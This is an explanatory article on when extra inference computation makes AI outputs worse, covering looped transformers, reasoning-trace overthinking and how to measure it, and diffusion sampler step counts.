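# When more inference computation makes AI outputs worse

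## Iterative inference computation and the shapes its returns can take

Inference computation, also known as test-time compute, is the computation an AI model uses to produce an output after training. In an ordinary neural network, the input passes through each layer once, so the network's size fixes the amount of computation. Many current systems can vary the amount. An image generator can clean up a picture in ten steps or a thousand, and a language model can write a few lines of working or fifty pages before it answers. Users can often choose the amount, for instance through the effort setting that language model providers offer. More computation usually improves the output, but sometimes it makes no difference or makes the output worse.

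The way extra computation could damage an answer depends on what the system carries from one step to the next and how a further step can change it.

### Four kinds of iteration

A diffusion model makes images, sound or video by removing noise. During training, the network receives real pictures with random noise added at many strengths and learns to estimate the originals. To generate a picture, a program called a sampler starts from pure noise. It passes the noisy picture through the network, uses the output as a direction towards less noise, moves the picture a short way in that direction, and repeats. The state carried from each step to the next is the half-finished picture or, in many systems, a compressed version of it.

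The path from pure noise to a clean picture has a fixed start and end, so raising a sampler from 50 denoising steps to 51 divides the same path into slightly shorter pieces rather than adding a step at the end. Shorter pieces reduce discretisation error, the error from following a continuous path in finite steps, but they do not correct the network's wrong predictions. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* that the gains from adding steps typically flatten after a few dozen. Some samplers call the network twice per step, so researchers usually count network evaluations (NFE) instead of steps.

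Looping is a way to get more computation out of a language model without making it larger. Most language models are Transformers, stacks of different layers through which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes once. A looped Transformer sends its intermediate result through the same layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one with 3.5 billion parameters, named Huginn. Its first two layers turn the text into an internal representation $e$. A block $R$ of four layers then updates a hidden state $s$, which starts out random:

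$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \quad i = 1, \dots, r$$

Huginn's hidden state is a list of 5,280 numbers for each token of the text. Each loop replaces it with a new version, and the model outputs no words between loops. After the last loop, two final layers turn the hidden state $s_r$ into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, Huginn's eight physical layers amount to a depth of 132.

An extra loop in Huginn continues the process past the point where it would have stopped, whereas an extra denoising step divides a fixed path more finely. This distinction is not exact for all looped models. In LoopFormer, which Le, Doan and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *Looped Transformers*, each update depends on how much of the loop budget has been used, so a larger budget can change all the updates.

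Reasoning models do their extra work by writing a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before answering. Each step runs the network on the text so far, produces a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it. The state is therefore the question plus everything the model has written. Because a step doesn't change earlier tokens, a wrong line of algebra stays in the trace. The model can write a correction further down, but later tokens then depend on both the mistake and the correction. Normally the model ends the trace by producing an end marker. *Budget forcing*, a technique set out in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), overrides that choice. The software blocks the end marker and can insert the word "Wait" to lengthen the reasoning, or inserts the marker early to shorten it.

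In self-refinement, a model criticises and rewrites whole drafts of its own output. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*. The model answers, then criticises the answer without writing a new one. If the critique ends in a pass, the model keeps its first answer. Otherwise it writes a revision. Each new round starts from the previous draft, usually with its critique. A round can overwrite the whole draft, including the parts that were right, which no single reasoning token can do. The model also generates many tokens one at a time within each round, so token-by-token iteration is nested inside self-refinement.

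### Sequential and parallel computation

All of this computation is slow because it is sequential, with each step building on the last. A looped model cannot start its fifth pass until it finishes the fourth, so running the block $R$ times multiplies the waiting time by $R$, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains.

Parallel computation divides the same budget among independent attempts and combines their results at the end. A language model can answer a question eight times and take the majority answer, run several candidate programs on test cases, or ask a judge (often another language model) to choose. With diffusion models, Ma and colleagues draw many starting noises, denoise each one and keep the picture that scores best. An error in one attempt cannot spread to the others, but no attempt can build on another's partial result, and there has to be some way to choose the final output.

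Neither sequential nor parallel methods are always better. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), earlier work had not shown that sequential methods with off-the-shelf models give better answers than parallel ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found parallel attempts most useful on plain question-and-answer tests and least useful where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a command line.

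The size of the budget does not determine whether extra computation helps either. Yang and colleagues gave five models 100 programming tasks. When each model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the public examples, 31 outcomes were better than with a single attempt and none were worse. When each model used a higher budget to write three programs and judge them itself, 18 outcomes were better and 61 were worse. The selection rule changed along with the budget, so this comparison cannot show that the extra program caused the losses. Much of the loss came from how the software handled failed judgments. When it instead kept the first available candidate whenever the judging stage returned nothing usable, accuracy rose from 8.6 percentage points below a single attempt to 3.6 points above it.

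### The return curve

A *return curve* plots output quality against the amount of inference computation for a given model, task and metric. Changing any of these can change the curve's shape. The curve may rise throughout or stay flat. In a *peaked return*, quality rises to a best point and then falls. In *inverse scaling*, quality falls over the whole range tested. Testing a different range can lead to a different classification. A curve that rises up to 32 steps may peak at 200, and apparent inverse scaling may be the falling part of a peaked return that rose below the tested range.

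Studies have found both rising and peaked curves. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on computer networks, with no plateau. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several studies in which accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning trace and then drops, though whether the length itself causes the drop is a separate question.

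Extra computation that improves results too little to be worthwhile is easy to confuse with extra computation that makes them worse. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Huginn scores 58.54% with 8 loops, 64.67% with 16 and 65.21% with 32, in figures that Le and colleagues collect. The last doubling adds about half a point and, in a separate speed test, cuts output from 380 to 201 tokens a second. Most users would stop at 16, but accuracy is still rising, so they would choose 32 if computation were unlimited. With unlimited computation, they would be indifferent to more loops if accuracy were flat and would refuse them only if it were falling.

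Let $Q(n)$ be the quality of the output after $n$ steps, and let $c$ be the value of the computation each step uses, in the same units. The net value $Q(n) - cn$ peaks when the gain from another step drops below $c$, even if $Q$ never falls. An "optimal amount of thinking" in this sense is therefore not evidence that more steps make the output worse.

A return curve is also an average over many questions, and a flat average can hide a lot of movement. Some answers flip from wrong to right as computation increases, others from right to wrong. Yang and colleagues write the change in accuracy from a revision as

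$$\Delta = (1 - p)\,r - p\,d$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that become right, and $d$ the share of right answers that become wrong. Revision helps exactly when $p < r/(r+d)$. Suppose it repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. The break-even point is then 80% accuracy: a model that starts at 60% gains 5 points, and one that starts at 90% loses 2.5.

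If $r$ and $d$ stayed constant and summed to less than one, accuracy would move steadily towards $r/(r+d)$, rising if it started below that value and falling if it started above. It could rise and then fall only if the rates changed between rounds. This could happen, for instance, if the model ran out of easy errors to fix but kept spoiling correct answers at the same rate.

### Why more computation should help

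There are good reasons to expect more computation to help. One pass through a network performs a limited number of sequential operations, and some problems need more. Looping the network or having it write out intermediate results provides the additional operations. In diffusion models, taking more, smaller denoising steps follows the intended path more closely. A model that writes a program can use its remaining budget to run the program and fix it if it crashes.

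Tasks also differ in how much work they take. AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that in cybersecurity and software engineering, the number of tokens an AI agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets the agent complete some longer tasks.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the gains from larger token budgets in six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points. The results varied widely (reported as ±10.4 and ±11.0,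 respectively), and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems, so the average gain was about one and a half problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added 0.3 points.

These gains come more from long runs of work than from one long reasoning trace, because the models could submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they were also told whether each submission was correct. Without that signal, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points.

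These curves cannot fall, even if a model's later submissions are worse, because each run kept the score of its best submission. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, results dropped on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it.

### The word "overthinking"

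Researchers often describe such cases as "overthinking", a word that has had several meanings. In 2017 it referred to wasted computation. *IDK Cascades* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2017) suggested that image classifiers that use a lot of computation "overthink" easy pictures. Six models that used very different amounts of computation were all correct on the same 48% or so of images in a standard test set, so the model that used the least would have been enough for those images.

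Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, presented at a conference in 2019, applied the idea to a single network. They attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers to produce early guesses, and said that a network overthinks an image if one of those guesses is already correct. They called the effect wasteful when the remaining layers add nothing, which happened for up to about 95% of images. They called it destructive when the final answer is wrong, which accounted for up to about half of a network's errors. To reduce the waste, they used early exits, where the network stops as soon as an internal classifier is confident enough.

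Later papers used one half of this definition or the other. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) used the word only for harm, in looped networks whose output degenerates after too many iterations. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) applied it to language models given incorrect worked examples in their prompts. Predictions read off at each layer became less accurate after a certain depth.

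When the term "overthinking" was applied to reasoning models, it again meant wasted computation. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed a model working out 2 plus 3 thirteen times. When the models they studied found a correct answer, the first solution was already correct in more than 92% of cases. Further training cut one model's output by 48.6% on a mathematics test with no loss of accuracy, which would be expected if the extra text had no effect on the answers. Within weeks, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for dropping promising lines of reasoning too early on hard problems.

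By 2026, when Hu and colleagues published their survey, "overthinking" covered both long-winded reasoning and reasoning that lowers accuracy. The two need separate names. In both cases, the model keeps reasoning after it reaches a correct answer. *Redundant overthinking* leaves that answer unchanged, while *harmful overthinking* ends in a wrong one, so only the harmful kind can make a return curve fall.

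## How to tell that extra computation causes the harm

Reasoning models tend to be wrong more often when they write more, but this is weak evidence that the extra writing causes the errors. Hard questions lead to both long reasoning traces and wrong answers. A model can also have trouble with one attempt at a question it usually solves, which makes that attempt both longer and less likely to be correct. Either way, accuracy would fall with length even if the extra tokens never caused an error.

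To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, researchers have compared several answers to the same question, set the length themselves, or cut off a single reasoning trace at successive points.

### Comparing answers to the same question

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that, on the hardest level of one mathematics benchmark, shorter traces correlated with higher accuracy in all three models it examined. Harder questions alone could produce this pattern, so the researchers generated 16 traces per question and tested the correlation among traces for the same question.

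*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each answer's length with the average length of the correct answers to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions the model nearly always or almost never solved. On the other questions, accuracy peaked at or slightly below that average and fell for both shorter and longer answers. Part of that peak may come from how length was measured, because correct answers are centered on their own average by definition, and the same shape would appear if wrong answers merely varied more in length.

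Comparing attempts at the same question does not control for the model getting confused on some of them. A confused model will write more and fail more often, even if the extra writing does no harm. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), phrases that models use when abandoning a strategy, such as "let me try another way", were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in wrong traces as in right ones.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, also tried to remove this confusion. They sampled 25 models repeatedly, paired a short answer with one at least 1.5 times as long, and kept only pairs that a language model judged to follow the same plan. In one small Qwen3 model, length and accuracy had a raw correlation of -0.252, which shrank to about zero when the plan was the same. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers to competition mathematics problems were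 only 0.5 percentage points less accurate (95% interval 0 to 1.0).

So wordiness alone seems to do little harm. But longer reasoning might still do harm by leading a model to swap a good plan for a bad one, and comparing pairs that share the same plan cannot detect that.

### Setting the length from outside

If researchers set the budget, easy and hard questions get the same budgets, so difficulty cannot explain a difference between them. Budget forcing works this way, as do experiments that give models larger budgets on tasks with built-in distractors. Researchers have to compare all the answers under one budget with all the answers under another. Models rarely use exactly the tokens they are given, and plotting accuracy against the tokens they did use lets difficulty confound the results again, because confused attempts run longest within each budget.

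Imposing a budget also changes more than how much a model reasons. Adding "Wait" to its trace may make it look for a mistake whether or not there is one. A large budget can also push the trace past the lengths the model was trained on. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same 24,000-token limit. One wrote the usual single continuous trace. The other worked in chunks of 8,000 tokens and carried only the question and the end of the previous chunk into the next. Up to the training limit, both improved at a similar rate with more tokens. Beyond it, the continuous version levelled off while the chunked version kept improving.

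Anyone who uses the first version will see the plateau, but this does not rule out that longer reasoning could have improved the answers further.

### Cutting one trace at successive points

In prefix probing, researchers generate a full reasoning trace, cut it at several points, and at each cut add text that ends the reasoning and ask the model for an answer. Any two cuts share the same question and the same reasoning up to the earlier cut, so a hard question or a bad start cannot explain a difference between their answers.

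Average accuracy among running traces can fall even if no answer changes, because traces on easy questions tend to finish early. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining traces drops from 75% to 50%. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, forced an answer every 512 tokens and found that accuracy among traces still running fell after about 2,000 tokens, but that decline alone doesn't show that extra computation made the answers worse.

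Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the forced answer after $T$ tokens is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $\tau$ be the length of the trace, and let $M(T)$ be the average of $A(T)$ over traces with $\tau \ge T$. For a later point $T'$,

$$M(T') - M(T) = \mathbb{E}[A(T') - A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] + \big(\mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - \mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]\big)$$

The first term is the change in accuracy among traces still running at both points, and the bracketed term is the effect of other traces finishing. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the harder problems of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy among running traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points among the traces that kept running, but the loss of finished traces lowered the average by 16.8. Zhou and his co-authors tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters, and wherever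 the curve fell, the cause was traces finishing.

They also measured the harm directly by taking 379 points at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a right answer and letting it continue four times from each. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations kept it, compared with 98.0% at the other points. Harmful overthinking does occur in this model, but it is rare and mostly confined to a few problems. The 3.6-point estimate may be a little high, because a model's first right answer is sometimes a lucky one.

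Forcing an answer is also an intervention. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, found signs that Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning after nearly half of early cuts, so its answers did not depend only on the text before the cut. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into the reasoning at 90 points where the model had a right answer. The model was right 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately afterwards, and its final answer was right 93.6% of the time when it was allowed to continue. A wrong forced answer can therefore be one that the model would have corrected with more reasoning.

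### Gains and losses at constant rates

The loss of right answers is only half of what more reasoning does, because it also corrects wrong ones. As with revisions, let each step correct a share $r$ of the wrong answers and lose a share $d$ of the right ones. Accuracy then moves from $a$ to

$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)r$$

Subtracting the break-even value $a^* = r/(r+d)$ from both sides gives

$$a' - a^* = (1 - r - d)(a - a^*)$$

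With $r = 0.2$ and $d = 0.05$, each step closes a quarter of the gap between a model's current accuracy and 0.80. Under this same process, a model that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.875, 0.856 and then 0.842, while a model that starts at 0.50 rises to 0.575, 0.631 and then 0.673. A falling curve may therefore only mean that the first answers were more accurate than the process can sustain.

The equation also shows why constant rates cannot produce a peak: as long as $r + d$ is less than 1, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. (If $r + d$ is more than 1, accuracy zigzags around $a^*$.)

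Accuracy can rise and then fall only if the overall rates at which the model corrects wrong answers and loses right ones change, but this can happen even if the rates for each question stay fixed. For example, a model might start out wrong on half the questions and correct half of its remaining errors there at each step, while on the other half it starts out right and loses 5% of its remaining right answers at each step. Average accuracy climbs from 50% to 87.6% after four steps, then drops to 79.9% after ten. Four steps is best for the full set but not for either half, since more steps would improve the first half and any steps at all make the second worse. Net accuracy can hide such losses, as when a model solves more tasks overall at a higher effort setting but fails some that it solved at a lower one.

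### Stopping at the first correct answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to measure harmful overthinking and produced one of the largest estimates of it. They split each trace into $N$ steps at its line breaks and forced an answer before the first step and after every step. They forced each answer by adding the words "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and an opening for the final answer. A separate language model then extracted the answer.

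Let $z_i$ be 1 if the answer after step $i$ is right and 0 otherwise, and let $\tau_y$ be the first step at which it is right (infinite if it never is). Everything after $\tau_y$ is overthinking, either harmful or redundant (they call the redundant kind "verbose"). The harmful overthinking rate $H$ is the share of all questions on which the model had a right answer at some point and ended with a wrong one:

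$$H = \Pr(\tau_y < \infty \text{ and } z_N = 0)$$

Caldarella and her colleagues tested five models that reason about images (DualMind-VLM, MM-Eureka, ThinkLite-VL, VL-Rethinker and R1-VL) on six benchmarks covering diagrams, visual mathematics and general questions about pictures. $H$ was 3.9% for DualMind-VLM on AI2D, a diagram benchmark, and 14.2% for R1-VL on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark. They also tested two models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on text. $H$ was 22.1% for Qwen3 and 20.3% for InternS1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 33.3% for both on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

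A judge model then compared the last correct prefix with the full trace in 4,842 harmful cases and classified each error as visual, logical or calculation. Calculation errors were not the most common kind for any model on any benchmark. In one trace, the model correctly answered 6 to a question about a picture of bricks, then claimed that two bricks were missing on the right side and changed its answer to 5. The instructions required the judge to choose a category even in ambiguous cases, so its labels are its best guess at the kind of error and cannot confirm that the added reasoning contained one.

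In their main result, Caldarella and colleagues compare each model's normal accuracy with its accuracy at an "optimal length", where it stops at the first point in its reasoning that gives a correct answer. Stopping there added nearly 10 points on average for the image models, more than they had gained from being trained to reason. On GPQA, Qwen3 scored 55.8% normally and 77.9% at the optimal length. On AIME 2025, the two scores were 58.3% and 91.7%. The researchers conclude that models are limited by their inability to stop at the right time.

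These gains equal $H$ by definition, so they are not separate evidence of harm. The "optimal" accuracy is the share of questions with at least one right answer along the trace. Subtracting the share whose final answer is right leaves the share that had a right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one, which is $H$.

The comparison also uses the answer key to pick the stopping point, so it counts a trace as a success if it was correct at any point, even by chance. Suppose the model above, with $r = 0.2$ and $d = 0.05$, has settled at 80% accuracy. After ten more steps its accuracy is still 80%, so the extra steps neither helped nor hurt on average. But only about 2% of traces were wrong throughout those steps, so the "optimal length" would score 98% and $H$ would be 18%. More frequent probing also raises the count of harmful cases. In 240 traces, Zhou and his co-authors found five with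 probes every 1,024 or 512 tokens and seven with probes every 256.

Caldarella and her colleagues reply that if random fluctuation were the main cause, multiple-choice questions should be at least as unstable as free-form ones, because a guess is more likely to be right. They found the reverse, with a harmful rate of 0.24 on free-form questions and 0.11 on multiple-choice ones. This is a good argument against blind guessing as the cause, since a model seldom guesses the right number. But a model that gives two plausible answers similar probabilities can switch between them in either format. The comparison also doesn't match the two groups for difficulty or number of probes per trace, and a longer trace has more chances to be right at least once.

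The pattern does not hold elsewhere either. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far accuracy fell from its best point to the end of each trace. The average loss over six models was 17.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple-choice, compared with 1.8 on MATH-500 and 4.9 on AIME, which are free-form.

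Caldarella and her colleagues also repeated their measurement on one model and one benchmark with three random seeds, two stopping phrases and two answer extractors. The runs agreed closely on which questions needed more reasoning, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of the wording. The repeats don't rule out an upward bias from using the answer key, because that bias would appear in every run.

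A stopping rule that needs no answer key lowered accuracy. Stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps reduced it from 66.5% to 64.3%, and stopping after two such steps reduced it to 63.2%. $H$ rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and to 14.1% with the two-step rule. Evidently, some of the traces that had lost a right answer would have returned to it if they had continued.

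Generating several answers at each cut reduces the effect of chance. Guan and colleagues cut 16 traces per question at successive points and generated 16 answers at each cut. Averaged over models and benchmarks, final accuracy was 9.03 points below each trace's peak. This probably overstates the loss, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. The researchers tested the effect by using fewer answers per cut, and the measured loss grew: 9.34 points with 12 answers, 9.87 with 8 and 11.07 with 4. These figures fall almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against one over the square root of the number of answers. If the line continues, the loss would be about 7 points with unlimited answers.

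Those 7 points would still depend on choosing the best cut for each trace in hindsight. Using the answer key to choose a separate stopping point for each trace raised accuracy from about 72% to 81%. A single token limit per question, shared by its 16 traces, raised it only to about 76%. Over half of the gain therefore came from stopping traces on the same question at different points, which general advice to "think less" could not achieve.

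Nguyen and her colleagues tested whether any of the drops are more than noise. They generated eight answers at each of a set of random cuts, fitted the closest accuracy curve that never falls, and simulated the drops that chance alone would produce if accuracy followed that curve. The average observed drop from an earlier cut to a later one was 1.17 points larger than in the simulations. For gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it was 3.56 points larger. This shows that some of the harm is real, but the average includes pairs of cuts with no drop, so it is not comparable with the loss from a trace's best point.

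Nguyen and colleagues also read a small sample of traces. In traces where the forced answer switched often between right and wrong, about 40% of the switches left the model's written answer unchanged. Of 14 traces where the forced answer became permanently wrong, only four visibly abandoned the right answer, and seven kept their earlier choice. So a change in the forced answer often does not mean that the model's reasoning rejected its earlier answer.

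The amount of harm depends heavily on the questions. With the answer key, Zhou and his co-authors gained only 1.8 points on MATH-500 with one model and 2.5 with another, close to the 1.8 that Guan and his colleagues found there. Each of Zhou's gains comes from only two traces, but the agreement suggests that long reasoning rarely spoils answers on such problems. The larger estimates come mainly from science, coding and visual questions, where models are less sure of their answers and using the answer key can raise scores more.

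### Token limits, small benchmarks and conflicting metrics

A model that reaches its token limit before it answers usually scores zero, so the longest traces look worst even if their reasoning is sound. In a study by Zhou and his co-authors, a limit of 4,096 tokens cut off 41% of all traces. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every 512 extra tokens, but by only 2.4 points among traces that ended on their own. *SEER* (2025) reports that on one programming problem, a model's failed answers had a median length of 9,489 tokens, compared with 8,296 for its successful ones, and lists truncation as one possible reason. Researchers can check for this effect by raising the limit or by reporting unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

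Accuracy on a small benchmark can peak by chance. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Guan and his colleagues pooled three years and sampled 16 traces per problem, but their interval for one model's accuracy still ran from 40.1% to 56.5%. Sampling more traces per problem barely narrows the interval when there are few problems. Comparing the same problems at different lengths helps more. For that model, the estimated loss from each trace's best point was 9.8 points, with an interval of 7.5 to 12.1.

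The choice of metric can also affect whether more reasoning looks harmful. Of the benchmarks Guan and his colleagues tested, MATH-500 had the largest share of reasoning tokens after the best point (78.8%) but the smallest loss of accuracy, so it is the worst case of overthinking by waste and the mildest by harm. Image researchers have a similar problem when two quality metrics give their best scores at different numbers of denoising steps.

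Whether an effect is positive or negative can even depend on the judge. In Wang and Reid's comparison of short and long answers with the same plan, models not trained to reason gained 0.4 points from length when one judge selected the pairs and lost 2.4 when another did. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the reasoning supports the answer. Nguyen and her colleagues had a language model score how well the reasoning justified correct answers, and traces cut short by a stopping rule scored lower than full ones in 63 of 64 comparisons.

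## Step counts in diffusion samplers

The user of a diffusion model sets the number of denoising steps before sampling starts, and every picture gets the same number, so difficulty cannot confound the results as it can with reasoning traces. If a model reliably makes worse pictures with 256 steps than with 96, the extra steps caused the decline. The mechanism is harder to explain, because standard sampling theory predicts that more steps make a sampler more accurate.

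### Sampling as a differential equation

Imagine taking every real picture and adding random noise of strength $t$ to each pixel. At a very large $t$ only noise is visible, and at $t = 0$ the pictures are clean. A sampler has to travel from the first collection to the second. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, describe the route with the probability-flow ODE, an ordinary differential equation that moves each noisy picture gradually as $t$ falls. At every noise level, the moving pictures have the same distribution as real pictures with that much noise. In its simplest form the equation is

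$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x - D(x;t)}{t}$$

where $x$ is the current picture and $D(x;t)$ is the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind it, weighted by how likely each one is. A trained network estimates this average. The starting noise is the only random ingredient, and from there the equation determines the finished picture.

A computer has to follow this path in finite steps. The simplest way is an Euler step, which takes the current direction and moves along it in a straight line from noise level $t$ to a lower level $t'$:

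$$x' = x + (t'-t)\,\frac{x - D(x;t)}{t} = \frac{t'}{t}\,x + \Big(1-\frac{t'}{t}\Big)D(x;t)$$

In Euler's method, a step from noise level 10 to noise level 8 keeps 80% of the current picture and mixes in 20% of the network's guess at the clean picture. A single step to zero would output the guess, which is a blur at high noise because it averages many different pictures. As the noise falls, fewer clean pictures remain plausible, so the guess sharpens and the direction of travel changes. Euler's method keeps the old direction until the next step.

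For a small step of length $h$, the error from one Euler step (the local error) is proportional to $h^2$. The whole path takes about $1/h$ steps, so the total error (the global error) is proportional to $h$, and doubling the number of steps halves it. Karras and his co-authors recommend Heun's method, which takes a provisional Euler step, runs the network again at the point it reaches, and then repeats the step from its starting point using the average of the two directions. This makes the local error proportional to $h^3$ and the global error proportional to $h^2$, so doubling the number of steps cuts the global error to about a quarter. Each step requires two network evaluations, except the last, which skips the correction because it would divide by a noise level of zero, so 18 steps require 35 evaluations.

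The spacing of the steps also matters. Spreading the error almost evenly over the path gave worse pictures than putting more of the steps at low noise levels, which suggests that errors near the end harm the picture most. Using Heun's method, better spacing and straighter paths, three existing models came close to their best scores with 3.2, 7.3 and 300 times fewer evaluations than with their original samplers.

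Those scores are Fréchet Inception Distances (FID), the usual measure of image generators. An image classifier turns tens of thousands of generated pictures, and a set of real ones, into lists of features. FID treats each set of features as a Gaussian cloud, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures the distance between the two clouds:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

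Lower is better. FID gets worse if individual pictures look wrong and also if they look fine but vary too little.

*Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?* (Khan, 2026) compared the two methods on EDM, a model Karras et al. trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs.

| Budget (network evaluations) | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, Euler | 19.57 | 5.99 | 3.83 | 3.16 |
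| FID, Heun | 4.000 | 2.786 | 2.790 | 2.793 |

Euler's method is still improving at 100 evaluations. Heun's method stops improving at 25, and its later changes are far smaller than the measurement noise, which Khan puts at about 0.05. Khan concludes that the solver's error is gone and attributes the remaining FID to the network alone, but some of it also comes from generating only 25,000 images, since smaller samples inflate FID. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023) used a larger sample in *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* and measured an FID of 1.97 for the same model at both 35 and 63 evaluations.

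Discretisation error thus explains why results are poor at low step counts and why curves level off. It cannot by itself explain a decline, because adding steps only brings the sampler closer to the end of the path that the network defines. If FID gets worse as steps are added, samples at the end of that path must have worse FID than those from the coarser sampler.

### When a smaller error exposes another

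The path can end in the wrong place because the network's estimates are inexact. This approximation error remains however small the steps are.

A small example shows how the two errors can interact. Suppose each "picture" is a single number, and the real ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sampling starts at noise level $\sqrt{3}$, where the noisy numbers have a standard deviation of 2, and takes Euler steps of equal length. The exact denoiser is $D(x;t) = x/(1+t^2)$. A flawed network that has learned a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1 would use $D(x;t) = 1.21x/(1.21+t^2)$. The samplers then produce numbers with these standard deviations:

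| Euler steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact denoiser | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Flawed network | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.07 |

With the exact denoiser, each doubling of the step count brings the output closer to the correct value of 1. With the flawed network, the output is best at eight steps and worsens as more are added. Coarse steps make the numbers too similar, the network's error makes them too varied, and at eight steps the two errors happen to cancel. Beyond eight steps, the discretisation error keeps shrinking and no longer offsets the network's error.

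Something similar may explain a mild decline in quality that Mathew, Kumara and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable Continuous-Time Consistency Distillation*. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 as a teacher for consistency models, which generate images in one or two steps. With a deterministic solver, the teacher's FID worsened from 2.08 at 35 evaluations to 2.22 at 199. Their explanation is that FID need not improve steadily once the model's own error dominates.

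Khan saw a larger decline in quality in a small, deliberately under-trained model that used flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the network directly learns which way to move each sample. Its FID was 41.07 at 10 evaluations, 39.69 at 25 and 42.27 at 100, and Khan attributes the rise after 25 to biases from the model's training. Cancellation between the two errors is consistent with both studies' curves, but it remains unconfirmed because neither study measured the errors separately.

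### Exposure bias

The network's errors also affect its later inputs. It is trained on real pictures with noise added, but during sampling it works on the results of its own earlier steps. These intermediate states are slightly off, and its predictions for them may be worse. This mismatch is called exposure bias. *PEEK* (Bai, Tan and Chen, 2026) expresses it as an extra error, equal to the network's average squared error on the states the sampler produces minus its average squared error on training states at the same noise level.

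In *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Yu and Zhan (2025) measured how sampled states diverge from training states. They added noise to real pictures, denoised them with a deterministic sampler, and compared each sampled state to the same picture with the correct amount of noise for that step. Relative to the training states, coarse structure in the sampled states gradually lost energy (the mean of the squared values), while fine detail lost energy only near the end.

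In a deterministic sampler, taking more steps does not by itself increase the total error from the network's mistakes. If the network's direction is off by about $\epsilon$ everywhere, a step of length $h$ adds an error of about $\epsilon h$, so the steps covering a path of length $T$ add about $\epsilon T$ in total, however many there are. The path may magnify early errors, but the amount depends on its length and shape, not on how finely the sampler divides it. In a language model, by contrast, each further token makes the path longer. Exposure bias, the build-up of error as a network works from its own imperfect outputs, can explain why a sampler levels off at a disappointing quality. A decline with more steps needs another cause, such as errors that cancelled out at lower step counts no longer doing so.

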